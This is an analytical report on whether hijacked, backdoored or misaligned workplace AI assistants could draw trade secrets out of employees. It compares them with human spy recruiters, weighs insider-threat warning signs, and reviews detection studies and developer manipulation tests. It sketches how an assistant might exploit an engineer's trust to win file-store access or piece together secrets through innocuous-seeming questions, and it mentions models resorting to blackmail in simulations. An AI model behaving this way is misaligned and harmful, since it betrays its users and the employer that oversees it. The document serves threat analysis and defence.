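Without asking her anything, a compromised assistant could report from the notes that a batch of blades failed in March, which supplier made them, that the team has moved the cooling holes, and who is working on the new version. But the notes do not give the new positions of the holes, and nobody has written down that she doubts the redesign will work.

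She might supply some of this during normal work. If she wants help with a stress calculation, the assistant needs dimensions and would naturally ask for them. She then has to decide whether the rule about restricted drawings also covers three numbers taken from one. She might reveal her doubts while complaining about a deadline. She might also mention that the colleague who runs the design store has just missed a promotion, which could interest a human recruiter more than a design detail such as the position of a cooling hole.

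However, she cannot recite the drawing from memory because a turbine blade's shape is far too complicated, and anyone who wanted to copy it would need the file. The most valuable thing she could provide is therefore access to the store. If she approved one permission request, the assistant could read every drawing she can and would no longer need her trust. Months of rapport might matter only for getting that approval, and might not be enough if the store also required a second person to approve the request.

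What an assistant could gain from her trust, and how long it would have, depends on what has gone wrong with it.

| Assistant | What it would gain from her trust | How long it would have |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | Mainly a quick answer or permission | Usually one conversation, or until someone deletes the instruction if it has entered the assistant's memory |
| Backdoored | Whatever the attacker trained it to seek when the trigger appears | Potentially as long as the employer uses the model |
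| Misaligned | Help with its own aim, such as an approval that it needs | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |

A hijacked assistant does not have to build a relationship with the engineer, because she already had one with it before it was hijacked. An outsider who takes over after a year of good service could exploit the trust built over that year in an afternoon. If the injected instruction lasts for only one conversation, a single well-timed permission request is more useful than a slow campaign. An instruction in the assistant's memory could last for months, but the outsider could adapt it to her answers only if they had some way to receive them and send new instructions.

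A backdoored assistant might have more time, but the attacker has to train its behaviour in advance, probably without knowing anything about this engineer. A general habit, such as seeking access to design files whenever a certain project comes up, seems more plausible than a campaign tailored to her.

A misaligned assistant might also have months or years to build rapport, but it has nobody to sell turbine drawings to. It would want them only if they served some aim of its own, such as finishing a task. The company would still lose control of who could read the drawings, but they might never reach a competitor.

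The closest equivalent to a case officer is an assistant whose operator has turned hostile. The operator can read months of conversations, decide what to ask next, and change the assistant's instructions on the day the engineer argues with her manager. An outsider who hijacks the assistant through a document usually has much less control.

### How an assistant compares with a human recruiter

A Cold War case officer could handle perhaps five agents, according to *The US-China AI Companion Race*, an essay in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk. The CIA could contact one of its best sources in Soviet military research only once every few months, and the occasional letters often left him feeling alone and underappreciated. By contrast, the engineer uses her assistant several times a day, and nobody thinks this is odd.

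Frequent contact also helps after recruitment. Usher said on SpyCast that looking after existing sources can take more time than finding new ones. Existing sources have financial needs, and some wake up frightened in the middle of the night and want to talk to their case officer. Software could answer at any hour if the source had a secure way to reach it.

SCSP claims that an AI system never forgets a detail and can recall past conversations word for word. The system that Gressel and colleagues built remembered less. It started each day with summaries of the previous days' conversations and only the last 20 messages in full, which may help explain why it forgot a participant's name. Newer assistants can remember more, but an employer may limit or turn off their memory. Memory also does not necessarily create friendship. Leibo and colleagues point out that a merchant can remember a regular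 customer without becoming her friend. They think a bond is more likely when a system also keeps a consistent personality and adapts to the individual user.

Software's clearest advantage is the number of people it can approach. SCSP says AI could develop hundreds of potential sources at once, and Usher said a computer system could meet tens of thousands of people in a day. This could change who is worth approaching. The romance-fraud gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied quickly drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because winning trust takes weeks of work. A system that could talk to everyone with little effort would have less reason to drop them.

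At the turbine company, though, perhaps a dozen people know how the new blade works, so being able to talk to thousands of people is much less useful. Asking 500 employees similar questions would also increase the assistant's risk of exposure, since any one of them might report it and the company could then search everyone's conversations for the same pattern. A human recruiter who fails with one person does not necessarily expose his other sources.

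A hijacked workplace assistant also saves the attacker money, because the employer pays for it. The gangs still found trafficked workers cheaper than AI, but they had to pay for whichever they used.

A human can do more in person than an assistant can. Tai Shen Kuo took his Pentagon source to restaurants and Las Vegas and put cash in his pocket, and the East Germans staged a wedding. SCSP imagines AI systems that appear on video as convincing people and adjust payments in digital currency to what a source delivers. It would be alarming if office software appeared as a person on video or offered payments. Someone outside the company could pay the engineer separately, but then she would know that she was dealing with more than her employer's assistant.

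Threats have the same disadvantage. Models have resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's simulations, but a threat would immediately show the engineer that her assistant was hostile. She might give in, but she could also report the threat, and her employer could then turn off the assistant, which is easier than getting rid of a human blackmailer.

The assistant's other great advantage is that nobody can arrest it. Mulligan writes that when a case officer is caught meeting a source, the best outcome is expulsion for the officer and prison for the source. Cameras and software that searches their recordings are making secret meetings more dangerous. In HSToday's *The Human-AI Cognitive Relationship*, Michael Varga, a former US insider-threat official, warns that when an AI system is someone's main influence there may be "no handler to arrest". He was writing about radicalisation, and he has a commercial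 interest in the threat because he sells a product for detecting manipulation by AI. But if an assistant is misaligned, there could literally be no handler. If it is compromised, a person is responsible, but he may be in a country that will not hand him over. The engineer can still be arrested if she knowingly helps.

Human recruiters can get some of these advantages by working online. Roman Rozhavsky, the head of FBI counterintelligence, said that virtual recruitment has largely replaced the tactics familiar from spy films, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary of his remarks, *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that five Western intelligence services have linked a group of "cover companies" to Chinese military intelligence, and that the FBI warned job applicants about them. A recruiter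 who poses as an employer online can stay abroad, contact many people and arrange a meeting or a payment when he needs one, but he still starts as a stranger.

### Whether software can form the bond

SCSP's report seems to contradict itself on whether AI can gain a target's trust. It says that an AI system can build rapport and trust over long conversations and deliver a recruitment pitch suited to the target's grievances. Elsewhere it describes the trust-building that leads someone to betray a country as "a complex psychological and emotional process that an algorithm cannot perform".

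The report's opening story, which a language model wrote, suggests that SCSP would reconcile these claims by having software find and develop a source and a human recruit him. In the story, an AI system contacts a discontented foreign researcher on a technical message board and exchanges messages with him for about a week. Once he seems willing to continue, a human case officer takes over and arranges to meet him.

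SCSP wants a human to decide whether to recruit someone, partly for legal and ethical reasons. It worries, for example, that a machine might exploit a personal tragedy in a way that an ethical officer would refuse to. Those are good reasons for an intelligence service to restrain its software, but they do not show that the software would fail without the restraint, and a hostile service might not care about them. The report offers no experiment to support its claim that software cannot form the bond. It quotes Richard Moore, then the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who called the relationship "uniquely stubbornly human". Former intelligence officers took part in the workshops behind the report. They know the work well but may overestimate how much of it only people can do.

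Mulligan, who did this work himself, disagrees that persuasion is a uniquely human skill. He says the best AI models already rival people at it in "specific, bounded settings". Usher cited a British study in which a manipulative AI system changed people's opinions on subjects such as healthcare and crime. But people can change their minds about healthcare in ten minutes without risking anything, so the study is weak evidence that an AI system could persuade someone to commit espionage.

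Experiments show that people can feel close to software they know is software. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner. The researchers told some students that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which had written the answers. Feelings of closeness rose by about 1.0 point among students who thought they were talking to an AI and 1.2 among those who thought they were talking to a person.

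Students who believed the partner was an AI also wrote replies that were about 8 percent shorter, but used personal and emotional language at about the same rate. This fits the earlier interviews with people who confided in chatbots they knew were programs. However, the researchers had prepared all the partner's answers in advance, and the AI had written its answers as fictional students with their own memories and friendships, which would seem odd coming from an office assistant. The students also had no secret to protect, and feeling closer to someone after 15 minutes doesn't show that they would risk prison for that person.

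Contrary to SCSP's sceptical passage, ChinaTalk predicts that by 2030 AI companions will conduct the most effective intelligence operations, partly because they could choose the right moment to approach someone, such as just after a missed promotion. The essay gives no example of this, and it uses the prediction to argue for banning Chinese companion apps from the US market. Its argument also relies on people becoming emotionally dependent on AI, which may be less likely with an office assistant if FDD is right to put companions in a separate category.

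*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) found that eight experts disagreed widely about which persuasion scenarios were riskiest. Some expected emotional bonding to be effective, while others did not.

Part of the dispute comes from treating elicitation and recruitment as the same thing. ChinaTalk predicts that many targets will not know they are leaking secrets. That is elicitation, and it requires very little loyalty. An engineer only has to find the assistant helpful and fail to notice that its questions, taken together, draw out secrets.

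SCSP's doubts are about recruitment, which requires much more. A recruit has to keep accepting the risk of prison. SCSP notes that people in this position may badly need human contact, and that a source who discovered he had risked his life for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating. Mariam Thompson revealed informants' identities because she was afraid of losing the man she loved. Few employees are likely to feel that way about software their company provides, and anyone who did could probably find a similar assistant.

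A workplace assistant may be able to get some of the benefits of recruiting an engineer without asking her to betray her employer. A human recruiter eventually has to ask for that betrayal, because he doesn't work for her employer and she usually knows it. Because her employer gave her the assistant, she could open the design store for it week after week and believe she was doing her job.

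## Would insider-threat warning signs reveal a manipulated employee?

Warning signs would probably not reveal an employee who doesn't know she is being manipulated. Most of the behaviours and circumstances that insider-threat programmes treat as warning signs concern people with something to hide, such as a foreign contact or a payment. An engineer who opens confidential design files because her assistant asks for them has nothing to hide, as far as she knows. An employee who knowingly helped a hostile assistant would show more signs, but still fewer than someone working for a human spy.

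### Where the indicators come from

Security agencies publish lists of indicators so that colleagues and managers know what to report. Herbig describes several American lists in an appendix to her study of spies. A 2008 list from the Defense Department's personnel security research centre distinguishes signs that a foreign service might want to recruit someone, signs that the person might agree, and signs that the person is already spying. A US Army regulation from 2010 lists unreported contact with foreign officials, attempts to obtain information the person has no need to know, and wealth with no obvious source.

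Researchers usually draw up lists of warning signs by studying past cases. The British study *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* examined 99 insider attacks through interviews with investigators, managers and co-workers who had known the person responsible. Some attackers were disgruntled employees, but others fitted types such as the show-off, the career criminal and the addict, so an employer that watches only for resentment will miss some of them.

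The lists also depend on people being willing to report their colleagues. Herbig cites a 1994 opinion poll in which respondents split evenly on whether people who saw someone breaking security rules should report him immediately or first advise him to stop. In later focus groups, people said they would report behaviour that was clearly a serious threat to security, so researchers compiled a core list of such behaviour in 2005, such as keeping classified material at home. Using this list is fairer than asking people to report a colleague's drinking or marital problems, but an employee who only talks to an approved assistant may never do anything on it.

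### The critical path

Many insider-threat specialists organise these signs with a model called the critical path. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes it as a sequence of four elements.

The path begins with predispositions that a person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric or drinking problem that affects judgement, difficulty getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people whose interests conflict with the employer's. Stress then aggravates these weaknesses. Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee who spied for South Africa, lost his mother suddenly, and about a year later doctors diagnosed his wife with cancer. He did most of his spying during the three years before his wife died.

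The next element is concerning behaviour, such as absences, arguments with colleagues or security violations. The last is a poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the behaviour or react so harshly that it makes matters worse. Shaw and Sellers say the risk grows as these elements accumulate, roughly in this order, and that very few employees show all of them. A good response can also stop someone from progressing further.

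Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. They also cite research on espionage from 2010, in which 92 percent of insiders had experienced at least one bad event at work, such as a poor performance review or a conflict with a colleague, before they gave a foreign government protected information. But they give no matching figures for colleagues who never spied. Most people who stay in a job long enough probably have a bad review or a quarrel, so the 92 percent figure may do little to distinguish spies from other employees.

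Preparations can also expose an insider. In a study of attacks on financial companies' information systems, other people, most often co-workers, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31 percent of cases. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* also includes in the model how insiders carry out their acts, which it calls "crime scripts".

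A manipulated employee doesn't fit this model well. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Even if that is true, an employee does not have to be hostile or troubled to answer a helpful assistant's questions. She also has no plan that a colleague could overhear. Shaw and Sellers, like CISA, count people who cause harm unwittingly as insiders, but the three historical cases they analyse in detail all involve deliberate acts.

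### Personal crises before espionage

Herbig's appendix gives the most detailed figures on spies' lives before they began spying. Of the 209 Americans in her study, 68 (33 percent) reportedly had trouble with debt. Twenty had marital problems, 20 entries record the start of an extramarital affair, and 19 people had separated or divorced. Seven had lost a family member or close friend. Some people are counted in more than one category.

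Herbig distinguishes a crisis that builds over months from the trigger that finally leads someone to act. She borrows the example of a person who is coping with a divorce until one more lawyer's bill arrives. An immediate financial crisis seems to have been a trigger for 16 of the 209 people, and a conflict at work or with another person for 16.

Once they were spying, 44 people (21 percent) showed unexplained affluence. Only 29 reportedly behaved radically differently from usual, 13 of them after the espionage had begun. The real numbers could be higher, since Herbig says much of the information is missing, and some of these signs came to light only if friends or colleagues noticed and were willing to mention them.

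Even so, the most common recorded crisis appears in only a third of the cases. The strongest signs also involve money, which a hostile assistant does not need to offer.

### Which signs would remain

The warning signs an employee shows depend on whether she knows she is disclosing secrets. *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017) uses "spilling" to mean inadvertently disclosing information to people or places without clearance. An employee who spills secrets to a compromised assistant has no guilt to conceal, but one who knowingly helps it, as the simulated researcher Jenny helped Atlas, has reason to be nervous and cover her tracks.

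Undisclosed foreign contacts are among the most useful signs of ordinary espionage, but this sign would mostly be absent if an AI assistant manipulated the employee. David Slater could have reported his correspondent on the dating site as a foreign contact. An employee has no reason to report the assistant her employer gave her, and she cannot report a foreign service that has hijacked it without her knowledge. If she later agreed to meet a human recruiter, that meeting would be a contact she could report.

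Unexplained money would also be missing as a warning sign, because an assistant can get answers without paying for them. An employee may be in debt, but if she doesn't know that anyone wants to buy the secrets she holds, debt cannot explain why she disclosed them. But an employee who knowingly helps might be paid by someone outside the company, and the money could show up in her spending, as with any other spy.

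Travel can show where a spy met a handler or came into contact with a foreign service. Ana Montes, the analyst who spied for Cuba, had spent a year of college in Madrid, where Shaw and Sellers say Cuban intelligence may have recruited her. A workplace assistant is already on the employee's computer, so the employee, whether unwitting or knowing, doesn't have to travel to talk to it.

Unusual access or copying is more likely to remain as a warning sign. If the engineer approves a request and her assistant opens every drawing in the restricted store, the store's records should show it. But the records may not look strange, because she is entitled to see the drawings, the assistant may be acting under her name, and it could open a few each week while she works on the blade. If she tells it three dimensions from memory, the store may have no record at all. An employee who knowingly helps is easier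 to catch if she searches for files unrelated to her job.

An employee might have a grievance before the assistant does anything. An engineer who has missed a promotion may confide in the assistant more, but so may a happy one who just wants help with a calculation. A grievance could be harder for colleagues to see if the engineer complains to the assistant instead of to them. If the assistant fed her resentment over several months, they might notice that she had changed.

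Isolation would be visible but hard to interpret. Wilder thinks people are particularly vulnerable if most of their work, play and relationships happen through devices and they find this more rewarding than anything else in their lives. She also notes that people online can make someone less lonely and steer them away from doing harm. In an office, hours of conversation with an assistant look like work. An employee who stops asking colleagues for advice may be growing dependent on the assistant, or may have found the assistant faster.

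An unwitting employee might show only slightly unusual access, or no sign at all. One who knowingly helps is more likely to seem anxious or secretive, although most of the spies Herbig studied had no reported change in behaviour.

### The recording device at OpenAI

A recent criminal case shows what access monitoring can catch. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on September 30 in an executive conference room in San Francisco, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Security cameras had recorded an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to use it.

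Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises further allegations. On October 5, Alfozan entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. That day, security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere and found his wallet, his ID and a similar device. Prosecutors also say that before the recorder was in place, he repeatedly used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

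*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports the FBI's claim that the engineer used the chatbot to work out how to plant a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors have charged him with using or trying to use such a device, and a court has not decided whether he did. Nothing in the allegations suggests that an AI system manipulated him.

If the allegations are true, the cameras recorded someone in a place where he had no right to be, which is the kind of violation access monitoring detects best. The questions about meeting rooms seem to have become important only after staff found the recorder. Many employees ask about rooms and calendars for ordinary reasons. The turbine engineer would be much harder to catch, because she would be using an approved tool to open files she is allowed to open, and would leave no device behind a television.

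The case also involves foreign contacts and travel, but they appear in the arguments over whether to jail him before trial. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), and the FBI says he and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. These facts may help show that he could flee, but they are weaker evidence of spying, since a Saudi citizen can have innocent reasons to know people in his own country and travel there.

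Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the alleged OpenAI spy says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that the defendant was stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation is complete. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that by early December he was out of jail on a $1 million bond and prosecutors were asking a judge to return him to custody.

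The organisation's response also matters. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about security practices before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Those warnings were about the company's practices, not this engineer, so a list of personal indicators would not have captured them.

### How well the signs predict

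A warning sign can be common among known spies and still be a poor way to identify future ones. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) examined this problem for the US Defense Department, using published research and interviews with nine specialists in psychological assessment. Its preface calls the critical path a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model.

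Baweja and colleagues found solid evidence that personality and mental health are related to the risk of insider attacks. But few studies include psychological data, and those that do often collected it after the attack. Many are studies of individual cases, which may not apply to other people. The researchers concluded that it was too early to screen every applicant, partly because screening is expensive and applicants hide their problems to get hired. All nine specialists favoured screening more people than the department did at the time, and the researchers recommended starting with the most sensitive jobs. The report deals mainly with intentional attacks, so it offers even less support for using these signs to find employees who have been deceived.

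Wilder describes four traits that psychologists consistently find in spies: psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity. She adds that many people, perhaps most, have some features of these traits but will never do anything wrong. The crisis that pushes someone into spying, such as a long-held rage over a perceived slight, may also be invisible to colleagues.

Rarity makes prediction harder still. Suppose that a company has 10,000 employees and that a hostile assistant is successfully exploiting five of them. This proportion, 5 in 10,000, is the base rate. The company has a test that flags 90 percent of affected employees and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On average it would flag 4.5 of the five, along with about 500 of the remaining 9,995. The share of alerts that are right is:

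share = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the proportion of affected employees the test detects, and f is the proportion of unaffected employees it wrongly flags. With these figures, about 0.9 percent of alerts are correct.

These numbers are invented for illustration, and a detection rate of 90 percent is generous. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Test | Affected employees flagged (of 5) | Others flagged (of 9,995) | Alerts that are right |
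|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Detects 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Detects 20%, wrongly flags 5% | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Debt alone, if it affects 33% of the five and 10% of the others | 1.7 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

The third row is probably closer to the truth for manipulated employees, because they would lack most of the signs involving contacts and money. The debt row uses the 33 percent figure for Herbig's spies and an assumed 10 percent for ordinary staff. Even 33 percent may be too high for employees deceived by an assistant, since there is no particular reason to expect them to be in debt as often as spies.

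Suppose five of 10,000 employees are being manipulated and a test detects 90 percent of them. For half of its alerts to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about five of the other 9,995 employees. There is no evidence that personal indicators are close to that accurate.

An alert still carries some information. In the original example, a flagged employee is about 18 times as likely to be affected as an employee chosen at random. That could justify a quick check of whether her recent file access matched her work, but it is far too weak to justify an accusation. A second test with the same error rates would leave alerts on about four affected employees and 25 others, so 14 percent of the remaining alerts would be right. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. Debt, divorce and heavy drinking often occur together, so checking for all three would help much less.

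### What to do about distressed staff

The 500 people wrongly flagged in the example would include many who are lonely, grieving or short of money. An investigation could hurt them and might create the hostility it was meant to find. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterwards that he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him.

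Treating distress as suspicious could also increase the danger from a hostile assistant. An employee who fears that a manager will report her depression has another reason to discuss it with an AI assistant instead. Baweja and colleagues warn that screening can lower morale and discourage people from applying for jobs. Some of the people harmed would have no connection with espionage except a problem they share with some convicted spies.

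Defenders of these programmes reply that the aim can be to help employees. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a paper that recommends employee assistance programmes and suggests using software to analyse the emotional tone of employees' language, so that employers can support those under serious stress before they reach a critical point. If an alert leads only to an offer of counselling or help with debt, a false alarm does much less damage, and some of the 500 might welcome the offer.

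That is a good argument for offering help but a weaker one for surveillance, because employers can offer counselling to everyone without scoring anyone's messages. If the software also read what employees told their assistants, many would have good reason to stop trusting both the assistant and the offer of help. The counselling office should at least be separate from the one that can take away a clearance, or employees may avoid it for the same reason they avoid their managers.

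Support could make some employees less dependent on an assistant, and perhaps less willing to knowingly help one obtain secrets. It would do little to stop a contented engineer who hands over drawings because she thinks her assistant needs them for her work.

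## Can the manipulation be detected in the assistant or its conversations?

An engineer may show no warning signs while her assistant manipulates her, but the assistant has to send her messages to do it. She, a reviewer or a piece of software might notice something odd in them. In experiments, most people noticed little, while the best software caught nearly all of the scams that researchers had written to test it. Nobody seems to have tested such software on an office assistant that draws out secrets slowly, and developers' published tests do not cover that case either.

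### What users notice

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested whether people would notice that a company's security chatbot had started giving them bad advice. They asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop to set up with the chatbot's help. Each person did five tasks in varying order: choosing a password, configuring the firewall, setting up antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive and adjusting the screen lock. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly swapped in a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

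Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Lit and colleagues also report that people completed 16 of the 30 tasks by following bad advice, fewer than those numbers imply, so the exact rate is uncertain. Nobody reported suspecting deception.

Participants distrusted the hostile chatbot in 17 of 28 rated tasks, compared with 8 of 42 for the sound one, but some followed its advice anyway. One complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then chose a password made from the names of a person and a pet. Another had little confidence in its instructions for setting up a firewall but followed them, having never configured one.

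People doubted the chatbot mainly because of what they already knew. Most recognised that turning off the screen lock was unsafe, but installing several antivirus programs sounded sensible to those who did not know that a computer should run only one. People also judged the chatbot by whether its directions worked. One person lost all trust in it after trying to follow its firewall directions in the wrong program. Another trusted it slightly more after terrible advice, apparently because it had correctly explained where to find a setting. People may therefore find it especially hard to doubt a hostile assistant that is otherwise competent.

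Fifteen people are too few to give a reliable rate. They also could not look anything up online and were told to act on the chatbot's advice. However, elicitation is probably harder to notice than bad advice. An engineer can know that a three-letter password is weak, but a relevant question about her work contains no mistake to recognise.

Asking employees to report manipulation may not achieve much. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people had a button for flagging suspicious messages while a chatbot helped them plan a trip and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages followed instructions to manipulate, including one that encouraged people to put internal message threads and client names in the presentation. Eighty percent of participants flagged none of the ten, and briefing people beforehand about the tactics made no significant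 difference.

Warnings during the conversation worked better. Some participants saw an animated dog that barked when software detected manipulation, and they could dismiss its warning. They followed 53.7 percent of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 percent among people who had no help. They did not flag more messages, so the warnings seem to have changed their decisions without making them better at spotting manipulation. Requiring a written reply to each warning gave no clear extra benefit. Each group had only 30 people, though.

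Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, among 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. An interface that highlighted manipulative wording and explained its purpose reduced the shift in people's beliefs towards that aim by 78 percent. But the interface also disclosed the chatbot's hidden incentives, which an employer would not normally know. Both experiments measured whether people accepted a chatbot's views or suggestions, so a warning might be more or less effective at stopping someone from answering a chatbot's question.

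### Signs in the conversation

To check whether an assistant is drawing information out of an employee, a reviewer could look for the five signs in the table. They are based on how human elicitors and the chatbots in earlier trials behaved. No published experiment appears to have tested this set of signs in an office.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The assistant asks for something that the task does not need | It misunderstood the task |
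| It returns to a subject that the employee declined to discuss | It lost track of her refusal |
| It promises to keep what she says confidential | It is repeating a privacy policy |
| It discourages her from consulting colleagues | She asked for help with a private matter |
| It appeals to their relationship when it asks for access | It has an overfriendly style |

An appeal to the user's relationship with the assistant is probably the strongest of these signs, because friendship doesn't justify giving the assistant access to a folder. A promise of confidentiality also deserves attention, because an assistant cannot guarantee it if its supplier or the employer stores the conversations.

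Counting the questions an assistant asks would miss some attempts to draw out information. Zhang and colleagues include false statements among their chatbots' strategies, because people often reveal the truth when they correct a mistake.

Manipulation may be visible only across a series of messages that each look innocent. Suppose the engineer wants help with a stress calculation, and her assistant asks which alloy the new blade uses. A week later it asks how many blades failed inspection, so that it can plan a production schedule. Then, while helping her write an email, it asks who approves changes to the drawings. Each question is relevant to its task, but together the answers reveal the state of a secret project and who controls the design store. Someone who read only one of the three conversations would have no reason to object.

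Even the whole sequence might be innocent, since an engineer who works on one blade all month will get many questions about it. A reviewer could compare her assistant's questions with those that other engineers' assistants ask during similar work. That requires linking conversations over weeks, which makes the review much more intrusive.

Fraudsters also work gradually. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) describes attacks that build pressure and commitment over many messages instead of requesting sensitive information at the start. The older detectors tested in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) relied too much on open exchanges of sensitive information, so they caught clumsy attackers who kept asking for it more easily than those who built trust slowly and obtained only part of what they wanted.

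Empathy alone is a poor sign of manipulation. Employees bring assistants real problems, and any decent assistant would respond kindly to someone whose father had died. The most successful chatbot in the Beijing trial impressed users mainly with its competence. A filter for warmth would flag a lot of ordinary kindness and miss a businesslike assistant that asked useful questions. Sympathy is more suspicious when the assistant also asks for something the task does not need.

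### How accurate is detection software?

Software can recognise some deceptive conversations very well. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models could protect a renter in 300 invented conversations about housing, 240 of them scams. At each step of a conversation, the model could let the renter continue, suggest checking something, give a warning or stop the conversation. The best model intervened in nearly every scam and in only one of the 60 honest conversations, but another never intervened.

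The detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) did about as well on a different collection. It missed two scams and wrongly flagged four of 150 harmless conversations, all of which had begun with a wrong number.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues used software that checked one exchange at a time for manipulation. It agreed with their script on 92 percent of messages when they selected it, but on only about 80 percent during the experiment. Most of the disagreements were alerts about messages the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. Some of these alerts may have been right, because the chatbot chose its own wording. But two researchers who checked a sample each found manipulation in only 2 percent of the supposedly neutral messages.

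| Detector | Material | Manipulation caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Xu and colleagues) | Rental scams | 96.3% | 1.7% of honest conversations |
| GPT-4o (Xu and colleagues) | Rental scams | 55.4% | 20.0% of honest conversations |
| GPT-4.1-mini (Xu and colleagues) | Rental scams | 50.0% | 1.7% of honest conversations |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Xu and colleagues) | Rental scams | 24.2% | 31.7% of honest conversations |
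| Qwen2.5 7B (Xu and colleagues) | Rental scams | 0% | 0% of honest conversations |
| Detector with summary-based memory | Conversational scams | All but two scams | 2.7% of harmless conversations |
| Software in *AI Watchdog* | Single chatbot messages | About 87% | About 25% of neutral messages |

Software like that in the last row would give an employee who received 40 ordinary replies a day about ten false alarms, and she would probably soon start ignoring them. The share of alerts that were correct would also be smaller than in the experiment, where about a third of the messages were manipulative.

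The rental results look more promising, but those scams all led to a request for something like a payment or an application document. The scammer's messages were also fixed in advance and did not change when a model became suspicious. An assistant trying to learn which blade design failed might never make a request that stands out, and it could change its approach if the employee hesitated.

A model can be right to intervene without identifying the problem. When a contact had no real connection with the property on offer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 51 of 60 conversations but correctly identified what was wrong in only 16. Other models identified the problem but did not recommend stopping. Given complete transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini identified in 31 cases that the contact had no authority to act for the landlord, yet recommended continuing in all of them. An employer that relied on such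 a model's recommendations would miss problems the model had identified.

Some forms of manipulation also seem harder to recognise than others. In *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 scored between 65.2 and 89.7 percent and were consistently weak at detecting content that undermines a person's autonomy. Discouraging an employee from asking her colleagues probably belongs in that category.

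*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) suggests that automatic scoring works best when the question is narrow. A program that classified sales claims as accurate, misleading or false agreed with human coding in all 30 cases checked. Another program, which scored how positive or negative a committee's discussion was, agreed only 76.9 percent of the time, so the researchers dropped it. Judging whether a question was necessary for an engineer's task is probably closer to the second problem.

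### What developers' tests measure

Developers test models for manipulation before releasing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test for something fairly close to exploiting trust. To reach the higher of the company's two thresholds for harmful manipulation, a model must be able to run a deceptive influence campaign with less than 10 percent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust on its own, and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

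In the test, the model was told to run two campaigns lasting several weeks on simulated social media, one to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and the other to inflame divisions between groups. A variant of the model with reduced safety training received median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32.

These scores were in the range for the higher threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer measure differences in ability. Claude simulated the targets, so the test also could not show whether a real person would come to trust the model. The fully trained version refused to take part. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that its reduced-safety variant was slightly less capable on the campaign test than Mythos 5.1.

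*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one side. Others read cards with arguments for one side.

The researchers used another AI model to look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the policy conversations. Cues appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers told Gemini to use them. They still appeared in 8.8 percent when the researchers gave it only a secret goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

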